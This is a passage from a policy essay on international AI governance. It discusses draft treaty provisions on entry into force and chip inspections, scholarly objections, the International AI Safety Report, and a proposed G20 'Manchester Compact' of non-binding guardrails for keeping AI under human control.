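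The draft has no article on entry into force, although other clauses depend on that date. The 120 days for finding chips start then, and the date separates existing models, which developers may retrain only up to 10^23 operations, from new ones. If American and Chinese ratification were enough, the treaty could begin quickly, but it might not cover the Netherlands and therefore ASML's machines. If every important chip-making country had to ratify, each could block the treaty. The Montreal Protocol avoided both problems by requiring eleven ratifications from countries that together used two-thirds of the controlled chemicals. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by countries that together hold, say, 80 percent of AI chips.

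Taiwan could not simply sign, because most governments do not recognize it as a state. The draft borrows a good solution from nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its reactors under an agreement that includes the United States, and a similar agreement could cover its chip factories.

### Objections to a treaty

Trager and colleagues doubted in 2023 that AI inspections could follow the IAEA's model. IAEA inspectors check only the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons, but AI inspectors would have to visit the leading powers, which hold the secrets worth stealing. They also thought that referring violations to the Security Council would be too slow and political. They proposed that each country regulate its own companies instead. MIRI's draft agreement would send in foreign inspectors and forbid them to carry away data or storage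 devices, though an expert could still remember a new training method.

Others think a treaty is unrealistic for now. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to strengthen existing summits, standards bodies and voluntary codes instead. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas prefer a framework convention that lists planned protocols and dates for negotiating them. Setting dates is sensible, since the climate convention shows how long a framework can go without effective limits.

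Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose reaching it in stages. The United States and China would start by issuing a joint declaration on responsible AI and sharing some information. In the second stage they would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems and notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits only in the third stage. Scher and colleagues answer the charge that chip registers and research bans would help authoritarian governments by arguing that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in ten people or fewer. That argument is a reason to want some treaty, but it doesn't justify leaving out a court of appeal.

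### The International AI Safety Report

Ozone negotiators had regular scientific assessments, and the AI field has begun to produce its own. The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, after hosting the first AI safety summit in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries, and the second appeared in February 2026. The report is meant to summarize the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them, but it does not recommend policies.

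Governments nominate members of an advisory panel for Bengio's report, but their delegates do not approve its text line by line, as they do with the climate panel's summaries. His team can therefore work faster and write more bluntly, but governments can more easily ignore the result.

No treaty or statute requires anyone to act on the international report's findings, whereas the Montreal Protocol ties its regular reviews to expert assessments. The EU's scientific panel can also prompt the Commission to designate a model as dangerous. An AI treaty could give the report similar weight by requiring members to reconsider the training limits within, for example, three months of each edition, but none of the three designs includes this requirement.

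### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants this group of large economies, which includes the United States and China, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

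- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, especially in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Nothing proposed for the Compact would be legally binding. The announcement attaches no treaty, legal duty or penalty to it, and G20 leaders normally issue declarations rather than treaties. The binding rules the announcement promises are in a British cybersecurity bill, which would raise fines and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards "for discussion" before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

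Some of the guardrails could become law more easily than others. California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice already set deadlines for reporting incidents, so governments could agree on a common deadline and a shared definition of an incident. Independent checks would need rules on who licenses the experts and what they may see, and American legislators are still arguing about those rules.

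The first guardrail is the most important and the least ready. The day before Burnham spoke, the institute's leaders wrote to him that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, Faisal reports. Developers could not honestly comply with a law that required them to guarantee this, which was also the objection to the first version of California's SB 1047. A drafter could start with a narrower duty, such as requiring developers to be able to shut a model down within a few minutes and to prove to an inspector that they can.

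A non-binding compact could still acquire force. The Financial Action Task Force is not a treaty organization and its recommendations do not bind governments, but many countries have written them into law because being blacklisted makes it harder to deal with foreign banks. The British announcement proposes no such consequence for countries that ignore the Compact.
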